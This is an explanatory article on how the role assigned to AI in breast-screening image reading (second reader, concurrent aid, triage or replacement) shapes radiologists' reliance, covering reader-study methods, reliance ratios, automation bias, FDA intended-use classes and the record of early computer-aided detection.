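# AI as second reader or replacement: how the assigned role shapes clinicians' reliance

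## Second reader, replacement and the roles between them

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical images, and they give it different roles. In some, it checks cases that a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, has already read. In others, it sorts cases before anyone has read them or replaces one of the human readers. Role framing is what a hospital tells its clinicians, or what they can infer from the workflow, about the AI's role and the work that remains theirs.

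Clinicians may adjust to the role an AI is assigned. A radiologist who expects a colleague to check every case may read differently from one who knows that nobody will. Breast screening shows the possible roles most clearly because many programmes already have two readers for each case and rules for handling disagreements.

### One mammogram, five arrangements

A 58-year-old woman with no symptoms attends routine breast screening. Her mammogram consists of four X-ray images, two views of each breast. Someone must decide whether to return her to routine screening or call her back for further tests (recall).

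The NHS Breast Screening Programme in England requires double reading, in which two people read each mammogram. The first reader examines the images and records a decision. The second reader examines the same images, and the service chooses whether that reader can see the first decision or reads "blind". If both readers clear the mammogram, the woman returns to routine screening. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel can arbitrate. Some services also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to reduce unnecessary tests. Arbitration can reverse a mistaken recall, but it cannot catch a cancer that both readers cleared, because that case never reaches the arbiter.

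A second human reader finds more cancers and recalls more women. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, in a Dutch region, adding a blinded second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%. Programmes in the United States typically use one reader, as Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies of AI in screening.

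When AI is a second reader, its opinion is added to a first reading made without it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement in Aberdeen. The study, called GEMINI, included co-authors from the software's vendor. Two people read each mammogram as usual, with arbitration where necessary, while the AI processed the same images in the background. Staff saw its output only if it flagged a woman they had decided not to recall, so it could prompt another review but could not reverse a decision to recall. Human arbiters then looked again and made the final decision. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women; the arbiters recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer.

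A concurrent AI reader shows its output during the first reading. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists saw the AI's score below the four images and a coloured mark over any suspicious spot that scored 10 or more out of 100. The radiologists still made every decision. But when a radiologist forms an opinion with the marks in view, there is no record of what they would have concluded without them.

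Under triage, the AI reads each mammogram first, and its score determines how many people read it afterwards. Sossavi and colleagues set out the rule used in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. Mammograms scoring 1 to 7 went to one radiologist with no marks on the images, those scoring 8 or 9 went to one radiologist with marks, and those scoring 10 went to two radiologists with marks. Humans still made the decision, but a radiologist who knows the rule can infer from the route alone how suspicious the case is. In other triage schemes, software clears the mammograms with the lowest scores without any human reading, and in some versions it also automatically recalls the women with the highest scores, so for the women in these groups triage amounts to replacement.

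Replacement in the strict sense means that the AI does a reading that a person would otherwise have done. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with a Google system (and Google co-authors) on the records of 50,000 women from two London centres. One person and the AI read each mammogram independently. If both cleared the mammogram, no second person read it. Pairs of human arbiters settled disagreements. The arrangement halved the number of screen readings but shifted some of the work to arbitration, which rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall.

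When AI replaces a reader, small changes in the rule affect who reads a woman's images and whether she is recalled. Some simulated versions have no arbiter and recall her if either the human or the AI flags the images. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes a variant in which the AI counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first human, and a second human reads everything else. Which reader the AI replaces may also matter. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a simulation on 249,402 mammograms, found that slightly fewer cancers were caught when the AI replaced the second reader and found no evidence of a difference when it replaced the first.

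The literature often also uses "second reader" for AI that replaces one of two human votes, as Sossavi and colleagues and the title of the London study do. For the clinician, this is very different from adding AI to two human readers, because it leaves one person on the case instead of two. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (July 2026 version) also distinguish between the two. They favour double reading with AI support over double reading without it, but advise against replacing double reading with AI-supported single reading. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on very low-certainty evidence.

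The roles can also be defined by task, as Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol do in an editorial summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In their AI-first model, software might assemble the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the images; in their doctor-first model, software might draft the report afterwards. They also describe a case allocation model, which is close to triage.

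### Counting hits and misses

Sossavi and colleagues give 0.5% as the typical share of women with cancer in European programmes that screen every two years. At that rate, 50 women in a hypothetical group of 10,000 would have cancer. In this example, the readers recall 40 of the 50, along with 300 of the 9,950 healthy women.

- Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the readers catch: 40 of 50, or 80%. The 10 cancers they clear are false negatives.
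- Specificity is the share of healthy women whom they clear: 9,650 of 9,950, or 97%. The 300 healthy women they recall are false positives.

Even at 97% specificity, false positives outnumber detected cancers by more than seven to one, simply because there are so many healthy women.

Sensitivity also depends on how long researchers wait before they count a woman as healthy. Warren and colleagues waited 39 months and included cancers found between screens or at the next one. By that count, two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48%. This is much lower than the figures from studies with a shorter follow-up, but it is not comparable with them.

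Radiologists often give a grade, but these measures require a yes or no. The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) runs from 1 (nothing to report) through 2 (benign), 3 (probably benign) and 4 (suspicious) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), with 0 for an incomplete assessment and 6 for biopsy-proven cancer. The cut-off between negative and positive can change the results substantially. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read 200 mammograms. Their sensitivity was 84% and their specificity 64% when grade 3 counted as positive, compared with 74% and 84% when it counted as negative.

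### What a role consists of

A role has four parts. The first is the label, the name a vendor or hospital gives the AI, such as "assistant" or "independent reader". The second is the order of reading, meaning whether the clinician forms an opinion before seeing the AI's output, after seeing it, or without ever seeing it. The third is the power to decide, which for an AI can range from none to clearing a mammogram that no human will open. The fourth is responsibility for the result, such as who answers for a missed cancer.

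A hospital can change any of these components without changing the others. It could rename a concurrent reader "second reader" and leave the screen as it was, or keep the name and withhold the output until the radiologist has recorded a decision. In practice, the components tend to change together. Suppose a service drops its concurrent AI, installs one that replaces the second human reader, and finds that its radiologists now recall more women. They may be reading more carefully because no colleague will read after them. Perhaps the old AI's marks had led them to dismiss their suspicions, or perhaps they now expect to take the blame alone. More cases would not show which explanation is right, because several components changed at once. To find out which component mattered, researchers have to vary one and hold the others constant.

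Simulations have a different weakness, because they apply new rules to old readings and don't capture how readers would behave under those rules. Nine of the 13 studies in the review by Sossavi and colleagues worked this way. The London study had new arbitration decisions, but its first readings came from the archive and were made when the reader knew that a second human would follow. Those readings cannot show whether the same person would have read as carefully, or as cautiously, with software as the only partner. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for the triage part of GEMINI, which they simulated.

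### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's output when making decisions, which clinicians can do to varying extents. A radiologist can report high trust in a tool but show low reliance by repeatedly overruling it.

The experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gives an idea of how far reliance can vary between people. Its radiologists read the same mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. The one who did all the second readings had flagged 251 mammograms in the first session and withdrew 102 of those flags in the session with AI. The two who shared the first readings withdrew 66 of 321. Of the 102 withdrawals, 70 concerned healthy women and 32 concerned women with cancer. Calibrated reliance, which means following the AI where it is likely to be right and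 overruling it where it is likely to be wrong, would have dropped many of the 70 and kept most of the 32. (Some of these reversals would probably have happened anyway, since people do not always agree with their own readings of six weeks ago.)

Automation bias is following an automated output that is wrong, or missing something because the automation did not point to it. For example, a radiologist who would have graded a breast 4 enters 3 after seeing the AI's mistaken 3. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested this with 92 radiologists in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* by falsifying 8 of 30 AI grades. The radiologists' decisions followed incorrect grades as well as correct ones.

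Complacency is checking less because one assumes that the automation is working. For example, after weeks without a surprise, a radiologist may only glance at unmarked images while dealing with phone calls. This causes no error until the software misses a tumour. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, associates complacency with conditions like these, where other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. It seems more useful to use "complacency" for the reduced checking and "automation bias" for overlooking a tumour because the software did not mark it, since checking can decline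 long before any error appears.

Readers in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took 21 seconds per double reading without AI and 13 seconds with it. They may have become complacent and checked less, but they may also have wasted less time on harmless findings.

Under-reliance is the reverse error, in which clinicians overrule or ignore correct output. In the London study, arbiters dismissed the AI's flag for 93 women who had cancer or developed it within the follow-up period. That number overstates under-reliance because the AI had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the cancer's true location. An arbiter who looked there and found nothing had a sound reason to dismiss the flag.

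Anchoring means staying too close to the first opinion one has seen or formed, and it can occur without AI. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in English screening. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screen, a second reader who could see that decision agreed 74.7% of the time, and one who read blind agreed 69.8% of the time. When the first reader had cleared her, blinding made practically no difference. The comparison is observational, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reading was blind, although they had no earlier decision to see. Differences between centres must therefore explain some of the pattern in recalls.

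Who formed the first opinion also seems to matter. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) analysed Scottish data on 83,265 mammograms and found that second readers agreed more often with partners more experienced than themselves. They could not tell from the records whether the second reader had looked at the partner's decision. Anchoring can also work against the AI. A radiologist who has recorded "benign" may stick to that view even after seeing the AI's correct mark.

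### How a reader study works

Most measurements of these effects come from reader studies, in which several clinicians read the same set of old cases whose true results the researchers know from biopsies or follow-up. Either each clinician reads the cases both with and without AI, often some weeks apart so that memories fade, or the researchers randomly assign clinicians to different versions of the AI's output. Because the cases stay the same, a difference between conditions is easier to attribute to the AI than a difference between two hospitals would be.

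The studies never use a fair sample of ordinary cases, because it would have to be very large to include enough cancers or AI errors. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used 758 mammograms, 379 of them with cancer. At a prevalence of 0.5%, they would have needed about 76,000 ordinary mammograms to find that many cancers. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues made 27% of their AI grades wrong so that they would have enough errors to study. They did not go higher because more errors might have destroyed the radiologists' confidence in the tool.

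All this changes how people read. The 758 mammograms had already been through real screening, where sensitivity was 61% and specificity 98%. In the reader study, without AI, those figures were 81% and 67%. The authors think the radiologists gradually noticed how much cancer there was and lowered their threshold for suspicion. The study also used different radiologists, who had no earlier images or patient histories. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* reports a similar pattern in a laboratory, where readers who were free to choose how many cases to recall recalled between 18.5% and 34%, against about 10% for first screens in Australian practice. Its authors suggest that the readers expected more disease than usual and knew that no patient would come to harm.

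A result about AI can then be hard to interpret. Adding AI to the reader study lowered sensitivity from 81% to 75% and raised specificity from 67% to 86%. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it, and caught only 16 that they had missed. But the AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and both sensitivity and specificity moved back towards their levels in ordinary screening. The AI may have led the radiologists into errors, or it may have partly undone a habit that the experiment had created. The study design cannot show which happened.

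The timing of AI errors also differs from that in a clinic. When more than a quarter of the AI's grades are wrong, an alert reader may learn within minutes to be wary. In routine screening, a reader may see hundreds of uneventful mammograms before the first serious miss, so readers have far more time to become lax about checking than in a session of 15 cases.

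## How reliance on an AI reader is measured

The simplest measure of reliance in a reader study is the agreement fraction, the share of cases in which the clinician's final decision matches the AI's output. It is a poor measure of calibrated reliance, because a competent clinician and a competent AI will often agree without either influencing the other. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to diagnose 75 prostate MRI scans, look at the AI's answer and then finalise their diagnosis. The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's in 75.5% of cases, but their initial diagnoses had already matched it in 69.9%. When their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's, they changed it only 20.4% of the time.

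That last figure is the switch fraction. It excludes coincidental agreement between the clinician and the AI, but it counts switches to right and wrong answers equally.

Coincidental agreement with the AI can reverse a comparison between groups. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes a non-medical experiment in which some people saw the AI's advice together with the faces and others decided alone first. Those who saw the advice at once seemed to agree more with correct advice. But after the researchers accounted for first decisions that already matched the AI's advice, those who had decided alone first agreed more.

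### Trust scores and behaviour

A questionnaire that asks for a single trust score averages over cases that a well-calibrated radiologist would treat differently. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, 53% of respondents said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree. One of them commented that this held for easy cases, but less so when the breast tissue was harder to assess.

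*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) compared trust with behaviour in 223 dermatologists. They rated 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), first alone and then with the AI's rating shown, which the researchers had made wrong for 5 lesions. The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice, which is how far a dermatologist moved towards the AI's rating, divided by the distance between that rating and the dermatologist's first one. Trust scores explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice between dermatologists. The link was somewhat stronger in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of non-clinicians, where self-reported reliance explained 18.1% of the variation in how often participants followed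 the AI's advice.

Clinicians can also distrust advice and still take it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional cases each, with an AI recommendation for every case. The participants rated incorrect recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point trust scale, although one of the three questions behind the score asked how likely they were to act on the advice. They nevertheless accepted 374 of 748 incorrect recommendations, and they rejected 112 of 680 correct ones. (The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true rate of acceptance may be slightly higher.)

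In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust scores, agreement with the AI, and switching to its answer all fail to show whether people relied on it appropriately. Twenty of the experiments studied lay people, so the better measures have had little testing on clinicians.

### Four combinations and two ratios

To judge whether a clinician was right to follow the AI, researchers need to know whether the clinician's initial answer and the AI's answer were each correct. In a yes-or-no decision, this gives four combinations.

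| First opinion | AI | Clinician keeps the first opinion | Clinician changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct switch to the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Correct decision kept | Automation bias |
| Right | Right | Correct, but nobody can tell who decided it | Error against both opinions |
| Wrong | Wrong | Shared error | Correction against both opinions |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two ratios from the rows in which the clinician and the AI disagree:

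Relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI ÷ cases where the clinician began wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = correct decisions kept ÷ cases where the clinician began right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. A clinician who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and one who always ignores it gets the reverse scores. Calibrated reliance means scoring high on both. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 1 on both, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to recognise.

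In the study by Küper and colleagues, the dermatologists' initial answer was wrong and the AI's was right in 1,384 cases. They switched to the correct answer in 139 of these, a relative AI reliance of 0.10. In another 569 cases, their initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. They kept their answer in 487 of these, a relative self-reliance of 0.86. They appear to be cautious experts who underuse a helpful tool.

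The two ratios add up to 1 if clinicians switch with no idea of when the AI is right, however often they switch. For example, a clinician who blindly switches in 12% of disagreements would have ratios of 0.12 and 0.88. A sum above 1 means that clinicians switch more readily when the AI is right. The dermatologists' sum was 0.96, because they gave up 14% of their right answers and 10% of their wrong ones.

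The scoring may explain part of this. Answers between 41 and 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 35 to 45 on a benign lesion was scored as following bad advice, while one who began at 80 had to drop to 40 or below for the change to count as a correct switch. Measured by weight of advice, the dermatologists relied slightly more on correct ratings than on incorrect ones. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the dermatologists could tell good advice from bad, and the difference is small on both measures.

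Some researchers report only the sum of correct reliance on the AI and correct self-reliance, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. This sum doesn't show whether clinicians rely on the AI too much or too little, because a group that follows nearly all of the AI's advice can have the same sum as one that follows almost none. A high sum also doesn't prove that clinicians examined the advice, since they may feel less sure when they are wrong and so defer to the AI more readily.

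The ratios also leave out all cases where the clinician and the AI began with the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whose opinion decided them, but they can matter greatly to patients. The dermatologists and the AI were both initially wrong in 546 cases, and the dermatologists corrected 3 of them. Some might have reconsidered if the AI had not given the same wrong answer.

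Results also depend on which decision the researchers record. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assigned each breast-imaging case a BI-RADS category and then chose how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Researchers who recorded only the category would have scored those cases as correct.

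### Measuring reliance without a first opinion

Both ratios require the clinician to record an opinion before seeing the AI's output. Otherwise, researchers cannot distinguish errors the AI caused from errors the clinician would have made anyway. Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues saw each case and its recommendation together. Some of the 374 wrong recommendations they accepted may have matched the mistaken diagnosis they would have made alone.

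This difficulty arises in every case when the AI's output comes first, as it does with a concurrent reader, because no unaided answer is recorded beforehand. Researchers can instead use an earlier unaided reading of the same cases. In a second study, at least 30 days after the first, Chen and colleagues showed the same radiologists the AI's answer from the start and compared their readings of 50 cases with their earlier unaided ones. But some answers would have changed after a month even without the AI, and only another session without it would show how many to expect. The radiologists had also just seen their own results and the AI's from the first study, which could have changed how much they relied on it.

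Researchers can randomly assign clinicians to read the same cases with or without AI. If the group with AI makes more errors on the cases the AI gets wrong, the AI probably caused the extra errors. This comparison measures the average effect on a group, but it cannot identify which clinicians would have been right alone.

If a study has no unaided readings, researchers can only compare how often clinicians accept right and wrong advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists possible signs of excessive reliance, including an acceptance rate above the AI's accuracy and a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. The nurses and physicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues showed the first of these signs, accepting 66% of all recommendations when only 48% were correct. They did not show the second, since they accepted 84% of the correct recommendations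 and 50% of the incorrect ones.

Asking clinicians for a first opinion can anchor them to it, so ratios from a second-reader experiment may not hold when the same AI is used as a concurrent reader.

### How a better average can hide a loss

An overall score for appropriate reliance can improve even when people are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised this score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode incorrect advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

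The same can happen in cancer screening. In an invented example, the AI marks 48 of 60 cancers and leaves 12 unmarked. Clinicians would find 70% of either group unaided, and with the AI they act on 90% of the marked ones. The total found then depends on how well they search for the unmarked ones. They may still find 70% of these, or they may search less carefully and find only 40%.

| | Marked cancers found (of 48) | Unmarked cancers found (of 12) | Total (of 60) |
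|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 33.6 | 8.4 | 42.0 |
| With AI, 70% of unmarked cancers found | 43.2 | 8.4 | 51.6 |
| With AI, 40% of unmarked cancers found | 43.2 | 4.8 | 48.0 |

Overall sensitivity rises from 70% to 86% if the clinicians search as before, but only to 80% if they search less. A hospital that saw only the 80% would see an improvement and would not know that its clinicians now miss 3.6 cancers that they would have found alone. Experiments have measured such falls in clinicians' sensitivity.

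The loss lowers relative self-reliance but not relative AI reliance. Suppose the AI never causes clinicians to miss a marked cancer that they would have found alone, or to find an unmarked one that they would have missed. Relative AI reliance on the cancers is then 0.67 in both versions, because clinicians find 9.6 of the 14.4 marked cancers that they would have missed alone. Relative self-reliance is 1 if they search as before, but 0.57 if they find only 4.8 of the 8.4 unmarked cancers that they would have found alone.

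How many cancers can an AI miss before its help does more harm than good? Let *f* be the share of cancers that the AI misses, *u* the clinicians' unaided sensitivity, *a* their sensitivity on marked cancers and *m* their sensitivity on unmarked ones. With the AI, overall sensitivity is (1−*f*)*a* + *fm*. Without it, sensitivity is *u*, which is the same as (1−*f*)*u* + *fu*. Subtracting one from the other shows that assistance raises overall sensitivity if

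(1−*f*)(*a*−*u*) > *f*(*u*−*m*).

The left side is the gain on marked cancers and the right side is the loss on unmarked ones. In the version where clinicians search less, this becomes 0.2(1−*f*) > 0.3*f*, so *f* must be below 40%. The AI in the example misses 20%, so its gain is 16 percentage points and its loss is 6. The 10-point difference is the six extra cancers in the table.

Under this rule, even an AI that is worse than the clinicians can help them. If it found 65% of cancers and they found 70%, the total would still rise slightly. A hospital can estimate *f* by running the software on old cases, but not *m*, which depends on how thoroughly clinicians search when they have the AI. Their thoroughness may change with the role the hospital gives the AI.

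False positives should be counted in the same way. Suppose that the 60 cancers come from 10,000 women and that clinicians alone would recall 3% of the 9,940 healthy ones, or 298. The AI wrongly marks 5% of the healthy women, and clinicians recall 30% of those and 2% of the rest. They now recall 338 healthy women, even though they recall unmarked women less often than they would without the AI. If they also search less for unmarked cancers, the service finds six more cancers and raises 40 more false alarms. Whether the extra cancers found justify the extra false alarms is a value judgment that can't be calculated from the formula.

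Researchers should calculate the reliance ratios separately for women with and without cancer. Before seeing the AI's assessment, clinicians in the example are wrong about 18 women with cancer and 298 without. If the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs, it is right about roughly 14 of the 18 and 283 of the 298. A relative AI reliance for all women together would therefore depend almost entirely on false alarms, and clinicians could score above 0.9 without using the AI to correct a single missed cancer.

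### Readers who make the same mistakes

The break-even rule assumes that unaided clinicians find marked and unmarked cancers equally often. This is unlikely, because a faint tumour may be hard for both people and software to detect. Suppose that clinicians alone would find 37.2 of the 48 marked cancers and 4.8 of the 12 unmarked ones, which still totals 42. If they then find 40% of the unmarked cancers when using the AI, they have lost nothing, because they would find the same share without it.

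Poor results on cases the AI got wrong are therefore not enough to show automation bias. Researchers also need unaided readings of the same cases. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists gave a first opinion before seeing any AI output. These opinions were right in 67% of the cases where the AI was right and in 51% of those where it was wrong. This gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers chose at random which AI ratings would be wrong. If they had recorded only final decisions, they might have attributed all of it to the AI.

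Shared mistakes also reduce what a second reader can add. Suppose two readers each miss 18 of the 60 cancers, and the service recalls any woman either reader flags. If their mistakes are independent, the second reader finds 70% of the cancers the first missed, and both miss only 5.4 on average. If they miss the same 18, the second reader adds nothing, despite being just as skilled.

When an AI misses 12 of 60 cancers and a clinician misses 18, both will miss an average of 3.6 if their mistakes are independent, and 12 if the clinician misses every cancer the AI misses. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the AI's sensitivity alone how many of the clinician's missed cancers it will catch.

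Reliance can itself make a clinician's mistakes overlap with the AI's. In the worked example, a clinician who reads alone misses 3.6 of the 12 cancers that the AI misses, but one who searches less because of the AI misses 7.2. The clinician and the AI are then no longer independent readers, so anyone who treats their agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident.

A majority vote among readers improves on their individual accuracy only if they make different mistakes, so Chen and colleagues' prostate data give some idea of how independent readers remain when they use an AI. In the first study, radiologists recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They averaged 66.2% accuracy with its help, while their majority vote reached 73.3%. The AI alone scored 69.3%, three fewer correct cases out of 75 than the vote. In the second study, where the radiologists saw the AI's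 answer first, the vote scored 75% and the AI 76%. The radiologists may have shared more of the AI's mistakes when they saw its answer first, but some of the cases were different and the radiologists had received feedback between the studies.

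## The approved role and how the tool is used in practice

A company that wants to sell image-reading software in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, what the software is for. This statement of intended use defines the AI's official role. The FDA reviews the software for that use, and the company may market it only for that use. Doctors may use it differently, because the FDA regulates products and not medical practice. The way a radiologist uses the software can therefore drift from the approved role even if the software and its label stay the same.

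### Detection, diagnosis and triage

In a notice about premarket review, the FDA (2025) named four classes of radiology software that differ in what the software may show and what it leaves to the clinician.

| Class | What the software does | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks places that may be abnormal | Judges each mark and searches the rest of the image |
| Diagnosis | Rates how suspicious a lesion is | Makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment or tests |
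| Detection and diagnosis | Marks places and rates them | Reviews the whole image and decides |
| Triage and notification | Alerts clinicians to urgent cases | Reads every case, without marks |

The triage class is the most restricted. Under the federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, a triage product may not direct the clinician to a location in the image or remove a case from the reading queue. An American triage product can therefore only change which case a radiologist opens first, a much narrower role than triage has in European screening.

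The class also determines what the manufacturer has to prove. A manufacturer of triage software must show that triage is effective, for example by showing that clinicians get to urgent images sooner. A manufacturer of detection and diagnosis software must show that clinicians perform better with the software than without it when they use it as instructed. A radiologist who takes a triage alert as a diagnostic opinion is therefore using the software in a way that the manufacturer did not have to test.

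None of the four classes is called "second reader" or "concurrent reader". The instructions for each product set the order of reading. For diagnosis software, eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires the manufacturer to describe the "intended reading protocol" on the label. That protocol specifies whether clinicians read unaided first or with the output in view.

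The FDA defended these boundaries on 1 April 2026, when it refused a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, to exempt some of this software from premarket review. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency firmly opposed treating detection and diagnosis products as interchangeable.

### What one intended use allows

Transpara, a breast-screening product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, belongs to the combined detection and diagnosis class. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists its most recent clearance, dated 14 August 2026. The rule for this class, reproduced in Innolitics' *QDQ · Radiological Computer Assisted Detection/Diagnosis Software For Lesions Suspicious For Cancer*, excludes using the software to replace "a complete clinician's review".

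The intended-use statement from a November 2024 clearance of the same version, also reproduced by Innolitics, describes Transpara as a "concurrent reading aid" for physicians who interpret screening mammograms. The software marks suspicious regions, scores each one, and scores the whole examination for the likelihood of cancer. Under the same statement, physicians should not base decisions about a patient's care solely on the software's analysis.

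A radiologist may look at the software's marks immediately and use a region's score to help decide whether to recall a woman for a faint shadow. But she still has to read all four images herself, even if the mammogram has no marks and a low score. She must not clear or recall a woman because of the score alone.

The intended use of the American version of Transpara covers only help during a reading. The Swedish MASAI trial used an earlier version for triage, so someone who has read about the trial might assume that the American version is approved for triage too.

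The wording is also hard to enforce. The intended use sets no minimum time for a "complete" review and does not require the radiologist to record an opinion before looking at the marks. One radiologist may search an unmarked mammogram thoroughly while another glances at it for a few seconds, and both are officially using a concurrent reading aid.

### The first generation of detection software

Early computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography had a stricter reading order. In 1998, the FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker as a second reader. Radiologists were to read the mammogram unaided, then display the software's marks and look again at those places. They were not to drop a suspicion just because the software hadn't marked it, so CAD could add recalls but not remove any.

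CAD spread quickly through American screening, helped by extra payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. But researchers know little about how closely radiologists followed the protocol. The final report does not show when a radiologist looked at the CAD marks, and the large studies of CAD did not record it either.

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, which used AI tools for breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools often contradicted the radiologists' first judgment without giving a reason. Only the lung radiologists consistently used the results in their final decisions. The breast radiologists mostly did not, which suggests that some readers did not rely too heavily on the tool's marks but also got little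 use from them. The study covered only one hospital, so it does not show how common this was.

Two large studies measured the results of CAD in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, analysed 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities introduced CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare results at those facilities before and after the change and use the other 36 to account for general trends.

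*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) covers a later period, 2003 to 2009, when digital images had replaced much of the film. It compares how accurately 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it.

| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
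|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, specificity fell by more than chance could explain, which meant about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The biopsy rate rose by nearly 20%. Sensitivity also rose, but that could easily have been due to chance. Lehman and colleagues found neither a benefit nor extra false alarms overall. But among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). For a reader who catches 87% of cancers alone, this would mean catching about 78% with CAD. The interval is wide, so the true loss could be much smaller.

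### Did drift cause the disappointing results?

One explanation for these results is that radiologists drifted from using CAD as a second reader to using it concurrently, looking at the marks early, searching the rest of the image less carefully and dropping suspicions that CAD had not marked. Another is that the software was weak, with too many false marks and too few useful ones.

The two explanations predict different results. If radiologists follow the protocol and read as carefully as before, weak software can waste time and cause more false alarms, but it can't reduce sensitivity, because its marks can only add recalls. Fenton and colleagues found something close to this, so drift isn't needed to explain their results. False marks are a serious burden in screening because cancer is rare. If CAD put two false marks on the average mammogram, a radiologist would have to dismiss about 2,000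 of them for every five women with cancer.

Weak software alone does not explain the loss of sensitivity among Lehman's 107 radiologists. For CAD to have caused it, they would have had to read differently, such as by changing the order of the steps or taking less care in the unaided search. The loss does not prove that they drifted to concurrent use, because a radiologist can follow the official order exactly and still become complacent during the first reading, knowing that CAD will come afterwards. The loss may also reflect differences between the women or facilities, since nobody assigned mammograms to CAD at random.

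Studies that enforced the order of reading suggest that the software had some value. Freer and Ulissey (2001), in *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*, had radiologists read 12,860 mammograms unaided and then check the software's marks. The radiologists found 41 cancers unaided and eight more after seeing the marks, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But they knew they would see the marks afterward, so they may have missed some of the eight because they searched less carefully at first.

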